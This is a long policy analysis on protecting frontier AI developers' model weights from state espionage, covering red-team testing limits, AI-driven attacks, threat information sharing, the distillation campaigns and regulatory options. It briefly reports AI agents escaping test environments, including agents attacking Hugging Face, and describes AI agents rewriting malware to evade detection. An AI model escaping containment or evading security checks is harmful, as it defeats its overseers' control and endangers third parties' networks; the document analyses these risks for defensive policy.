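| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

After three failed attacks, the company can't rule out that the next one has a 63 per cent chance of success. The true chance may be far lower, but the tests haven't shown it. At one test every three years, the tenth test would come 27 years after the first, and the 59th would come 174 years after it. A nuclear plant normally undergoes two exercises in each three-year cycle, so stopping the attackers both times rules out only chances above 78 per cent. With the single exercise per cycle that the NRC plans, stopping them would rule out only chances above 95 per cent.

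The upper bound on an attack's chance of success needs to be low because a state can try again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that a single attempt has less than a 10 per cent chance, a company would need 29 failed attacks in a row.

Real tests are even less informative than the formula implies, because they are not independent. The same firm may test the same way each time, and if its staff don't know a certain method of attack, their tenth failure to break in provides no more evidence about that method than their first. The company also repairs old faults and introduces new ones between tests, so a result from three years ago may not apply to its current network.

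The testers are also much weaker than the attackers they imitate. Ten people working for 12 weeks put in about 2.3 person-years, while RAND's typical OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, puts in more than 40 times as much. The testers may not bribe or threaten anyone, so they can show what a recruited insider could steal but not how easily a foreign service could recruit one. They also have advantages, such as information from the company that a real attacker would have to find. Nobody knows how to combine these differences into a single correction to the test results.

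Tests are therefore much better at finding faults than at certifying safety. A company learns more from them if it records how far the attackers got, which defence stopped them and how long they went unnoticed, as well as whether they succeeded. In the earlier example of a theft over a slow connection, the thief's chances depended heavily on an assumed 1 per cent daily chance of detection. A red team could measure that chance instead by moving dummy data through the connection on several occasions and counting the days until someone noticed.

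### Whether AI makes testing cheap

AI models can now do much of the hacking in a state attack, as they did in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, proposes a pilot in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA would use AI to expand penetration testing and red teaming on federal networks. The pilot would also give the agencies experience with AI attackers before they offered to test a company.

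Using AI for the hacking would cut only part of the cost of a simulated attack. If an exercise costs $2 million, half of it for hacking, and AI makes the hacking 80 per cent cheaper, the total falls to $1.2 million. The company still has to pay for planning, intelligence and supervision, and for people who can talk their way into a building.

AI could make the biggest difference by repeating attacks. A company could run 59 AI attacks in the time a human team needs for one, and if all of them failed, the formula would give an upper bound of 5 per cent. But this bound would apply only to that model with those tools, because the runs show how much one attacker's results vary by chance, not how much attackers differ, which is what the company needs to know. A different model, or a person working with the same one, might succeed at once.

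The strongest AI attacker may be a developer's own unreleased model, which the developer can use to test its systems before outsiders have anything similar. But if that model also wrote and checked the company's code, it may overlook the same mistakes when it attacks, so developers should also test with a competitor's model.

AI attackers are also difficult to stop in time, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed. A human tester will normally stop when told to, but an AI agent could move to a supplier's network before anyone has read the alarm. A company can avoid this danger by having the AI attack a copy of its network that has no outside connections. But the copy will probably lack the kinds of fault that bank testers keep finding, such as a forgotten server or a spreadsheet full of passwords, and it won't include a tired analyst who misreads an alarm. AI attacks on a copy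 are a good way to find technical faults often and cheaply, but people still need to be in charge of the rarer tests on the live network.

### Letting both kinds of team try

A direct comparison could show whether companies need government testers. Four developers might each agree to two exercises with the same flags, one by a private team and one by an intelligence agency. The private team would go first at two companies and second at the other two. The companies would repair every fault as soon as the first team found it. If the second team independently found the same fault, the control team would let the testers continue as though it were still there, as CBEST allows. Neither team would see the other's report until both had finished.

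The trial should record how many routes to a flag only the agency found, and why it found them. If it succeeded through patience and ordinary tools, companies could buy longer private tests. If it relied on secret knowledge of how foreign services work, the government could share that knowledge with cleared private testers. Companies would need government hackers on their networks only if the agency's success depended on its own people and tools. Four companies are too few for precise statistics, but even one serious route that private testers had missed would be worth knowing about.

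The private teams may well reach the flags at every developer, in which case no developer needs an agency yet. This is quite likely at first, because outside assessments put the leading developers at around SL3 or lower. Developers should therefore start with private teams and invite an agency once those teams keep failing. But contracts, clearances and rules on disclosing flaws could take a long time to negotiate, so developers and agencies should begin negotiating while the private tests are still finding basic flaws, such as passwords stored in spreadsheets.

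## What can information sharing add?

A red-team exercise shows a company how a foreign intelligence service might attack it. Other victims can describe the methods a service is using now, and an intelligence agency can sometimes warn of an attack before it begins. Sharing this information costs far less than building a shielded data centre, but it helps only if the information arrives in time and the company can act on it.

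### What companies and governments can tell each other

The simplest thing to share is a technical trace, such as an internet address an attacker used, a malicious file or the behaviour of a group of fake accounts. A company that receives these traces can search its own logs for them within minutes. A description of the attacker's method takes more work to apply. Names of suspected agents are much more sensitive, and so are warnings of intent, such as a warning that a foreign service has made one developer's weights a priority.

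| Information | Who usually has it first | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | Companies and their cloud providers | Hours to weeks |
| Methods | Companies, security firms and intelligence agencies | Months or years |
| Names of suspected agents | Counterintelligence agencies, sometimes a previous employer | Until the service replaces the agent |
| Warnings of intent | Intelligence agencies | Until the service changes its plans |

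AI is making technical traces less useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents rewrote the tool until it went undetected. A shared list of such a group's malicious files could be out of date within hours.

The group's methods change more slowly than its files. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Microsoft published a report on this technique in July, two months before Anthropic's. A developer that reads either report can warn travelling staff about hotel networks, and that advice stays useful after the group has rewritten every file.

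Attacks happen on companies' machines, so AI developers can share the traces attackers leave and the methods they use without involving any government. Information about who the attackers are and what they intend mostly has to come from governments.

### How an ISAC works, and what became of the one for AI

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets companies in one sector exchange threat information with each other and with government. US banks, hospitals and water utilities all have one.

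Suppose a developer finds 40 suspicious accounts that all reach it through the same reseller. It sends the reseller's domain names and the request times to its ISAC. An analyst there removes the developer's name and any customer data, compares the domain names and times with earlier reports, and labels the warning to show how widely members may share it. The other members search their logs. One finds the same reseller and a second set of addresses, which it sends to the ISAC for all members to use.

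An ISAC also forwards government warnings. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed a federal advisory to water utilities two days after its release. It carried the label TLP:CLEAR, which lets recipients share it with anyone. The strictest label, TLP:RED, limits a warning to the people who received it directly.

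Removing the victim's name from a shared report hides the victim's identity less well in AI than in banking. There are only a few frontier developers, so an engineer at one could often guess which rival a report describes. Including cloud providers, chipmakers and data-centre companies in the sharing group would make guessing harder and bring in evidence that developers don't have.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to establish it with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House cyber director's office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called the effort an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion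 date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nobody has announced a launch since then.

The planned centre might not help developers much even if it opened. Under the Action Plan, it would spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, which includes many companies that use AI but don't build it. The AI-ISAC that Banerjee and Aarne propose is closer to what developers need, because it would let them exchange threat intelligence with the national security agencies.

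The government has moved faster on sharing information about software flaws. Under a June 2026 order, AI developers and operators of essential services share the flaws that advanced models discover, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. A federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle checks these reports, removes duplicates and sends them to the people who can fix the flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A developer benefits when one of the reports concerns its own software. But Gold Eagle handles only software flaws, so a company that suspects a spy on its staff or a theft of weights would have to go elsewhere.

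A developer could report an attack to the FBI or to CISA, which already accepts voluntary reports of attacks on AI systems. CISA's playbook (2025) explains how its partners can send these reports, which protections apply and what the agency does with the information.

Companies also have their own arrangements for sharing information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence from its 2026 misuse cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Neither statement shows how much the companies exchange or how quickly, and Anthropic's would be true even if it had shared very little.

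### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the best public case for judging what information sharing can do, because companies and government have both described the same campaigns.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so most of the accounts could have looked ordinary when viewed individually. OpenAI made similar accusations early that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

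The White House responded on 23 April with a memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (WYSU, 2026). He said the campaigns used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also promised that the government would share intelligence about them with US companies and help develop joint countermeasures (The Decoder, *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*). China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

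On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named the three companies from February and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the agencies' findings. Since at least late 2024, the six had taken billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They reached the models through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also spread the requests over pools of premium accounts to stay below usage limits.

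The advisory lists several warning signs: an account that runs day and night without the breaks a human user would take, a new subscription that reaches its maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in sync. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that use as much as a large business would.

The agencies also recommend responses that a suspected operator wouldn't notice. A developer can vary its answers, show less of the model's reasoning or quietly route the account to a weaker model. If it has confirmed malicious activity, it can alter the answers themselves. This could make the stolen data much less valuable. However, a legitimate customer whose software runs all night would show some of the same signs as a malicious operator, and might get a worse model than it paid for. If developers share their suspicions,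 one developer's false alarm about a reseller could lead every other developer to downgrade the reseller's customers. The agencies advise telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes, which protects their tests but doesn't help a wrongly suspected customer.

#### What the government added

Much of the advisory must describe what at least one developer already knew. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which US model each company targeted, and the most obvious source for that is the developers' own logs. The warning signs also come from account records, and were probably more useful to cloud providers and smaller AI companies than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

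The advisory combines evidence on four developers' models, which no developer could do from its own logs. A reseller that looks unremarkable to each developer may stand out when someone compares the evidence across all four. A well-run ISAC could have made the same comparison without secret intelligence.

The agencies also judged that the activity had occurred "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", but a company could hardly establish that from its customers' requests. They did not publish the evidence, so outsiders have to weigh their word against China's denial. The claim is also fairly modest, because a government can know about a practice without ordering it. It makes little difference to a developer deciding which accounts to block, but it matters more to officials considering sanctions or export rules.

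A government warning also carries authority. A cloud provider may hesitate to cut off a large reseller over a complaint from one AI company, but an advisory signed by three agencies gives the provider a much better reason to act.

The advisory came 138 days after the White House promised to share intelligence, more than six months after Anthropic's accusation and about 21 months after the campaigns began. The agencies may have warned developers privately before then, but any information they and the companies were sharing had not stopped distillation. By mid-2026, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released after Anthropic's February accusation. One distillation case in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

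By a rough calculation, such a delay could let through millions of exchanges. If the 16 million that Anthropic counted had been spread evenly over a year (an assumption for illustration), the campaigns would have made about 44,000 a day. At that rate, they would make about 6 million exchanges before a warning that took 138 days to reach a developer, compared with about 130,000 if the warning took three days.

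### Why spying on weights is harder to warn about

Someone who distils a model uses the developer's ordinary service, so every request passes through the developer's own systems and leaves a record that the developer can study months later. A distillation campaign also has to continue for a long time, so even a late warning can stop part of it. Because the same companies target several developers, each victim can supply part of the evidence.

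An intelligence service that steals weights may need to succeed only once. It chooses a route it expects nobody to watch, and it can delete some of the traces. If it uses a flaw or a recruited employee it has used nowhere else, other developers have nothing to compare. A warning sent afterwards can at least help them close the same route.

A company also has more reason to keep quiet about a theft of weights than about a distillation campaign, because the theft shows customers and investors that its security failed, while distillation suggests that its model is worth copying.

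Sharing among companies is therefore likely to work best against repeated campaigns with many targets. The most valuable message for preventing a single theft would be a warning that an attacker is planning it, which usually has to come from an intelligence agency. The distillation case provides little evidence that US agencies could deliver such a warning quickly.

### Why people hold back

An agency may have learned of a planned theft from a tapped telephone or an agent inside the foreign intelligence service. If the developer changes its defences, the service may guess how the plan leaked. Agencies often deal with this by writing a report in two parts, one with the source and a less sensitive one with the recommended action. The company might learn only that it should block certain network addresses or re-examine a supplier. This works well for traces of an attack, such as those addresses,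 but badly when the information itself reveals the source, as when only three people in the foreign service knew the plan.

Classified briefings can give a company more context, but few of its employees have clearances. In 2013, the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of US bank executives so that it could brief them on attacks that had been disrupting their websites for months. A similar briefing could persuade an AI company's leaders to spend more on security. However, they wouldn't be allowed to repeat what they heard to their engineers, who would still need a less sensitive version to know what to look for.

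#### The 2015 sharing law

Companies also worry about being sued, for example over customer data in a report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises them to share threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and limits how regulators may use what companies report.

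These protections have become unreliable. The law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the law had lapsed twice. A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but a company's lawyers may insist on examining each report, which could easily increase the delay from an hour to a week.

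The House has passed a renewal of the cyber information-sharing law until 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. It would also require the government to maintain the ability to share threat indicators in real time. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep the renewal, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version of the bill, and that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

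Even if the 2015 law were made permanent, it might not cover distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that solely break a consumer service's terms, and a lawyer could argue that some distillation does only that. Campaigns that use fraudulent identities and jailbreaks seem to go well beyond breaking terms, but companies would benefit from a clear answer. A bill introduced in October would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would let developers compare their figures, but it would not by itself extend the 2015 law's protections.

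The law on information sharing is little help with suspected spies because it covers only technical threats. A developer that warned a rival about a former employee could be sued for defamation or discrimination. Telling the FBI is safer, and the FBI can compare reports from several employers without passing rumors between them.

#### Competitors and regulators

Competition law rarely forbids companies from exchanging threat information. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to be a problem, and that statement doesn't expire with the 2015 law. Developers would run a greater risk if they agreed on whom to serve or what to charge. They can largely avoid that risk by exchanging evidence and letting each company decide for itself which accounts to close.

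Fear of regulators is harder to remove. Companies used to discuss attacks with officials in a federal council that shielded participants from antitrust and regulatory exposure. CISA created a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in the summer of 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*), but its founding document omits those protections (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). In November, President Trump's AI task force discussed ways for critical industries to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes described these only as possibilities.

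Congress could bar regulators from using what a developer tells an ISAC against that developer, while still letting them punish poor security they discover by other means. Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless company could report its worst failures just to avoid being punished for them.

Companies are sometimes reluctant to share information for reasons unrelated to the law. When the White House cyber director's office asked large technology companies about AI, security and information sharing, some hesitated to hand over sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI companies disclosed a series of other escapes, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Failures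 by a company's own models are more embarrassing than an outsider's attack, but these delays suggest that companies won't report quickly out of goodwill alone. Trump's AI task force is working on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

The government also needs someone to receive the reports. CISA is the obvious candidate, but it has lost much of its staff and is not a member of the task force. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, instead proposes a new "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). A fusion centre brings together analysts from different organisations to combine what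 they know, which would suit a campaign like the distillation one, where the evidence was scattered. But a new centre would still need the companies' trust and the agencies' secrets, and agreeing on who does what can take a long time, as it has with the AI-ISAC.

### How to tell whether sharing works

The most useful single measure is the time between one company detecting an attack and another being able to act on a warning. Suppose a developer notices an intrusion on 1 March and tells the ISAC on the 4th. The ISAC warns its members on the 5th, and a second developer blocks the attacker on the 9th, eight days after the intrusion was noticed. If the first developer had reported it on the first day, that would have saved up to three days, compared with the one day at most that a faster ISAC could save.

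A coming federal rule will require many companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have happened, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027. It may not cover distillation through ordinary accounts, because it covers only incidents that cause substantial harm, such as a serious loss of confidentiality. A voluntary group of AI developers could use the rule as a model for reporting by victims, but set a shorter deadline and include distillation.

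Judging an ISAC only on how quickly it shares warnings would reward it for forwarding every rumour. Its members should therefore also record how many warnings led them to something they had not already found, and how many led them to block innocent customers. When a warning reveals an attack, the recipient can search its old logs to see when the attack began. If the attacker had been in its systems for 60 days and the first victim had known about the attacker for 50 of them, faster sharing could have prevented most of the exposure.

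Intelligence agencies could keep the same record in secret, noting the day an analyst learns of a specific threat and the day the company receives information it can use. An inspector with the right clearance could check the entries and publish only the median delay and the number of warnings. Without these figures, nobody outside the government can tell whether an agency has nothing to report or is withholding a warning.

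A red-team exercise could test the whole process, from one developer detecting an attack to another receiving the warning. One team would attack two developers with the same tools, starting on the second a week after the first. If the first developer detected the attack on day three but the second had heard nothing by day seven, the sharing arrangement would have failed, and the organisers could see who had delayed the warning.

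## What could government help consist of, and what would it cost?

One of the cheapest ways a government can help an AI developer is to warn it about a planned theft. Officials can also write standards, pay for shielded buildings, pursue foreign hackers, or forbid a company from training a model until its security is good enough. More extensive help can fix weaknesses that advice can't, but it also gives officials more power over the company.

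### Six kinds of help

| Form of help | Gap it fills | Who has the authority in the US | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | No agreed description of good security | NIST, without a new law | Some staff time |
| Technical advice | Little knowledge of how states attack | The NSA and CISA, if the company agrees | Secrecy about its own weaknesses |
| Money for hardware and buildings | Protection that costs more than it is worth to one company | Congress, then agencies such as DARPA | Some control over how it uses the result |
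| Protection of supply chains | Parts that someone may have tampered with | Mainly the Commerce Department | Cheaper or faster suppliers |
| Action against attackers abroad | Attackers who face no consequences | The Justice Department, the Treasury, Cyber Command | Control over evidence and publicity |
| Licences with security conditions | Companies that underinvest unless forced | Congress, or Commerce for exports | Freedom to train or sell without permission |

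Standards are the easiest place for government to begin. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. It found no detailed standard for several important measures, including confidential computing and limits on outgoing data, so two companies that claim to have such a measure may mean different things. NIST could write the missing standards, but it consults widely and works slowly. It has been experimenting with quick early drafts, but these could entrench a practice before anyone knows whether it works.

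An intelligence agency can give companies advice that a public standard has to leave out. Rosen and Covino want the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres, to help them detect and analyse threats. Companies would first need to know which agency to contact. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained about the number of agencies that contact them, and the study recommends a single lead agency. The Cipher Brief suggests that the president choose one by naming AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector. The agency responsible for the sector could then offer services like the Energy Department's threat-sharing programme for electricity companies.

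Public money is most useful where nobody yet knows what protection will cost. Rosen and Covino propose a small pilot that would run a model under advanced security measures to find out whether they are feasible and what they cost. They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, so this funding would pay for expertise and tests rather than buildings.

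If a company takes larger sums, the terms may later change. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support it had already promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent. That included $3.2 billion for a programme to make trusted chips for the military. An AI developer that accepted a publicly funded data centre should therefore settle ownership before construction starts.

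IAPS, the think tank where Rosen now works, argued in 2025 that the government should use its legal powers to prevent theft and tampering in supply chains. Since 2019 the Commerce Department has been able to block technology deals that involve foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A ban removes a known bad supplier from the whole market at once, which no single customer could do. It does much less against a trusted supplier that a foreign intelligence service has secretly compromised.

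The evidence on pursuing attackers abroad is mixed. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but it has never been able to try them. The next year Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking it. Threats of sanctions may have some effect for a while. They will probably work less well for AI, because a state that expects a decisive military advantage will accept harsher penalties.

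Licensing is the most demanding of the six measures. The Biden administration's last export rules, published in January 2025, would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries and set security conditions for storing them. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, before most of them took effect. The Cipher Brief had urged the administration to consider similar requirements for models stored or trained abroad. Requiring a licence to train a model inside the United States would almost certainly need a new law.

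### What happened when other industries had to comply

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in existing rules that require US companies to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They count seven such regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards, though their overview also includes an eighth, for cloud providers that serve the government. They could not tell which regime produced the best security because companies publish too little about their performance, but the study is more useful for understanding why companies failed to follow the rules.

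Electricity companies relied on voluntary standards for decades. Their industry body, NERC, was created after a 1965 blackout that affected more than 30 million people, but it couldn't enforce its standards, and some companies did not fully comply. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, NERC asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005. AI developers resemble the grid in one way, because an attacker who wants a technique that several companies know can steal it from the least secure of them.

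Companies that assessed their own security were often wrong. The Defense Department let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules, until auditors in 2019 found that some didn't even use multifactor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win work. Health regulators also found widespread violations once they began checking organisations that had assessed themselves. This is a reason to discount AI developers' own ratings, including Google's statement that it had aligned a model with SL2.

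Outside checks can also be poor. Researchers who tested scanning tools for payment-card security found that some missed known flaws, so vulnerable companies received certificates. An auditor who only scans an AI developer's network could also miss flaws, and would learn nothing about its staff or buildings.

Some regimes had too few staff or lost their legal authority. The health regulator's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, leaving as few as 60 people to cover more than a million organisations. Slow approvals in the cloud programme led some agencies to use uncertified services. In the chemical programme, officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and in 2023 Congress let the programme lapse, so CISA can no longer enforce it.

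Staffing an AI regulator would be much easier, because a few dozen inspectors could know every frontier developer well. Keeping its guidance up to date would be harder. Guidance on chemical plants may remain partly useful after ten years, whereas parts of RAND's 2024 list of defences for SL3 are already out of date because AI has made hacking cheaper.

### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues use these cases to derive three sets of binding rules for AI developers and one purely cooperative arrangement, and they rate each one.

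| Option | Whom it covers | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that want help | Low | Low | Low |

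These are judgements about hypothetical schemes. The team interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. The ranking is still plausible, because each step down the table makes it easier for a company to stay out.

In the strictest option, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would submit a security plan, undergo inspections and simulated attacks by government teams, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that failed an inspection would first get time to fix the problem. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, and total fines might be capped at 2 per cent of annual revenue.

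For a hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, which the daily fines would reach after 78 days. If proper security cost $1 billion, the company might prefer to pay the fines. The proposal would also let the regulator halt training until the company has fixed the problem, and this power is the one that would really matter.

Even this option is meant to reach only SL3 and SL4. The option based on federal purchasing would require the equivalent of SL5 before a model may handle Secret or Top Secret data. No company can reach SL5 yet, so officials would have to waive the rule or do without frontier models for classified work. They would probably waive it because agencies already want these models, and a rule that is routinely waived does little to persuade companies to invest in security.

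An industry body would know the technology best and could update its rules fastest. However, Mitch and colleagues point out that even the industry-run regimes they studied depended on government-granted powers that AI companies' organisations do not have. Without those powers, an industry body could expel a careless member but could not stop it from carrying on.

### Where a nuclear plant's duty ends

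Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. US law divides responsibility for securing nuclear plants between the government and the plants' operators.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes only part of the design basis threat, its definition of the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes an assault by well-trained people who are willing to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an employee, and may attack in several groups at once. Since 2007 the definition has also included a cyberattack. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret, but the plant's owner knows them and has to hire, train and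 equip guards accordingly.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, limits the owner's duty by not requiring features designed specifically to withstand attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or someone else. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the rule in 1967, when an opponent of two planned reactors in Florida argued that they should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. A federal court upheld it the next year. The reasoning was that the country already pays for armed forces to deal with such enemies, and that a power company could neither predict nor match what a foreign military might do.

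In practice, the size of an attack matters more under the rule than who the attacker is, even though the wording suggests otherwise. Guards who see an armed team at the fence can't check who sent it, so they have to stop any assault up to the defined size. The government is responsible for larger ones, such as an air raid.

Nuclear plant owners also have to limit the harm from some events they have no duty to prevent. Their guards are not expected to shoot down an airliner, but since the attacks of 11 September 2001 the NRC has made owners plan how to keep the fuel cool after explosions or fire have destroyed large parts of the site.

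Defining which attackers nuclear plant owners must defend against invites lobbying, because each attacker added to the definition costs the owners money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded its definition after 2001. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC had dropped some weapons from the draft after the industry objected, which gave the appearance that the industry had influenced the threat assessment. The office wanted the NRC to assess the threat separately from what owners could afford.

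### Drawing the line for an AI developer

Copying the nuclear rule word for word would excuse AI companies from defending against the attacks that make their security a public concern. Enemy states rarely if ever attack American reactors, but foreign intelligence services probe American technology companies every day. A company would also have a strong reason to blame every theft on a state.

Disputes over who bears the losses from a state-linked attack can take years to settle. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, crippled the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused a claim of about $1.4 billion, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A developer under attack needs to know its duty immediately, so the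 line between its responsibilities and the government's cannot depend on identifying the attacker.

Drawing the line by the attacker's capability would work better. The government could require developers of the most dangerous models to withstand an operation of a stated size, using RAND's grades as a starting point. The natural level would be OC4, which covers standard operations by leading states. The classified part of the definition would describe methods that intelligence agencies have seen foreign services use, and would be shared with cleared employees at each company.

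A duty to defeat OC4 would immediately put all the leading companies in breach if outside assessments are right that they are at around SL3 or lower. The rule could start with OC3 and set a date for moving to OC4. Officials would have to revise the definition at least every year as AI tools improve.

The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker for attacks that would be left to the government. An air raid on a reactor would be an act of war, so fear of retaliation protects the plant. But countries tolerate much spying in peacetime and don't respond to stolen files with military force. If the law simply left OC5 operations to the government, in many cases nobody would be stopping them.

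The government's commitments would therefore also have to be written down. Officials could promise to warn a company within a set time of learning that a foreign intelligence service was targeting it, to vet staff in its most sensitive jobs, and to lend experts during an intrusion. The company would still have to limit the damage from attacks it could not stop, for example by keeping fewer copies of the model weights. Both sides would then have duties during the same attack. This suits espionage better than having the government take over from the company at a fixed point, because a single operation may combine a routine phishing email with a recruited engineer.

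### What exists in December 2026

No federal law requires US developers in general to protect their models against foreign states. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes as a commitment to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

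Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, using his own term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group should report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. That would be around the end of January 2027. At its first meeting, in October, the group set up committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, Asianet Newsable reported. A council of presidential science advisers will separately study risks. Clayton said after the meeting that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities" that companies and the government must guard against.

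None of these committees deals specifically with securing AI developers, though any of them could take it up. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would resemble RAND's third option, and its value would depend on whether the government gave it the power to punish members.

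The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its founding memo covers misuse of AI by foreign states and groups working for them, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, will coordinate investigations, recommend which cases to pursue and draft guidance on prosecutions. It adds no new powers and doesn't help keep attackers out, but it could help after a theft, when a company might otherwise deal with several offices that don't know about each other's cases.

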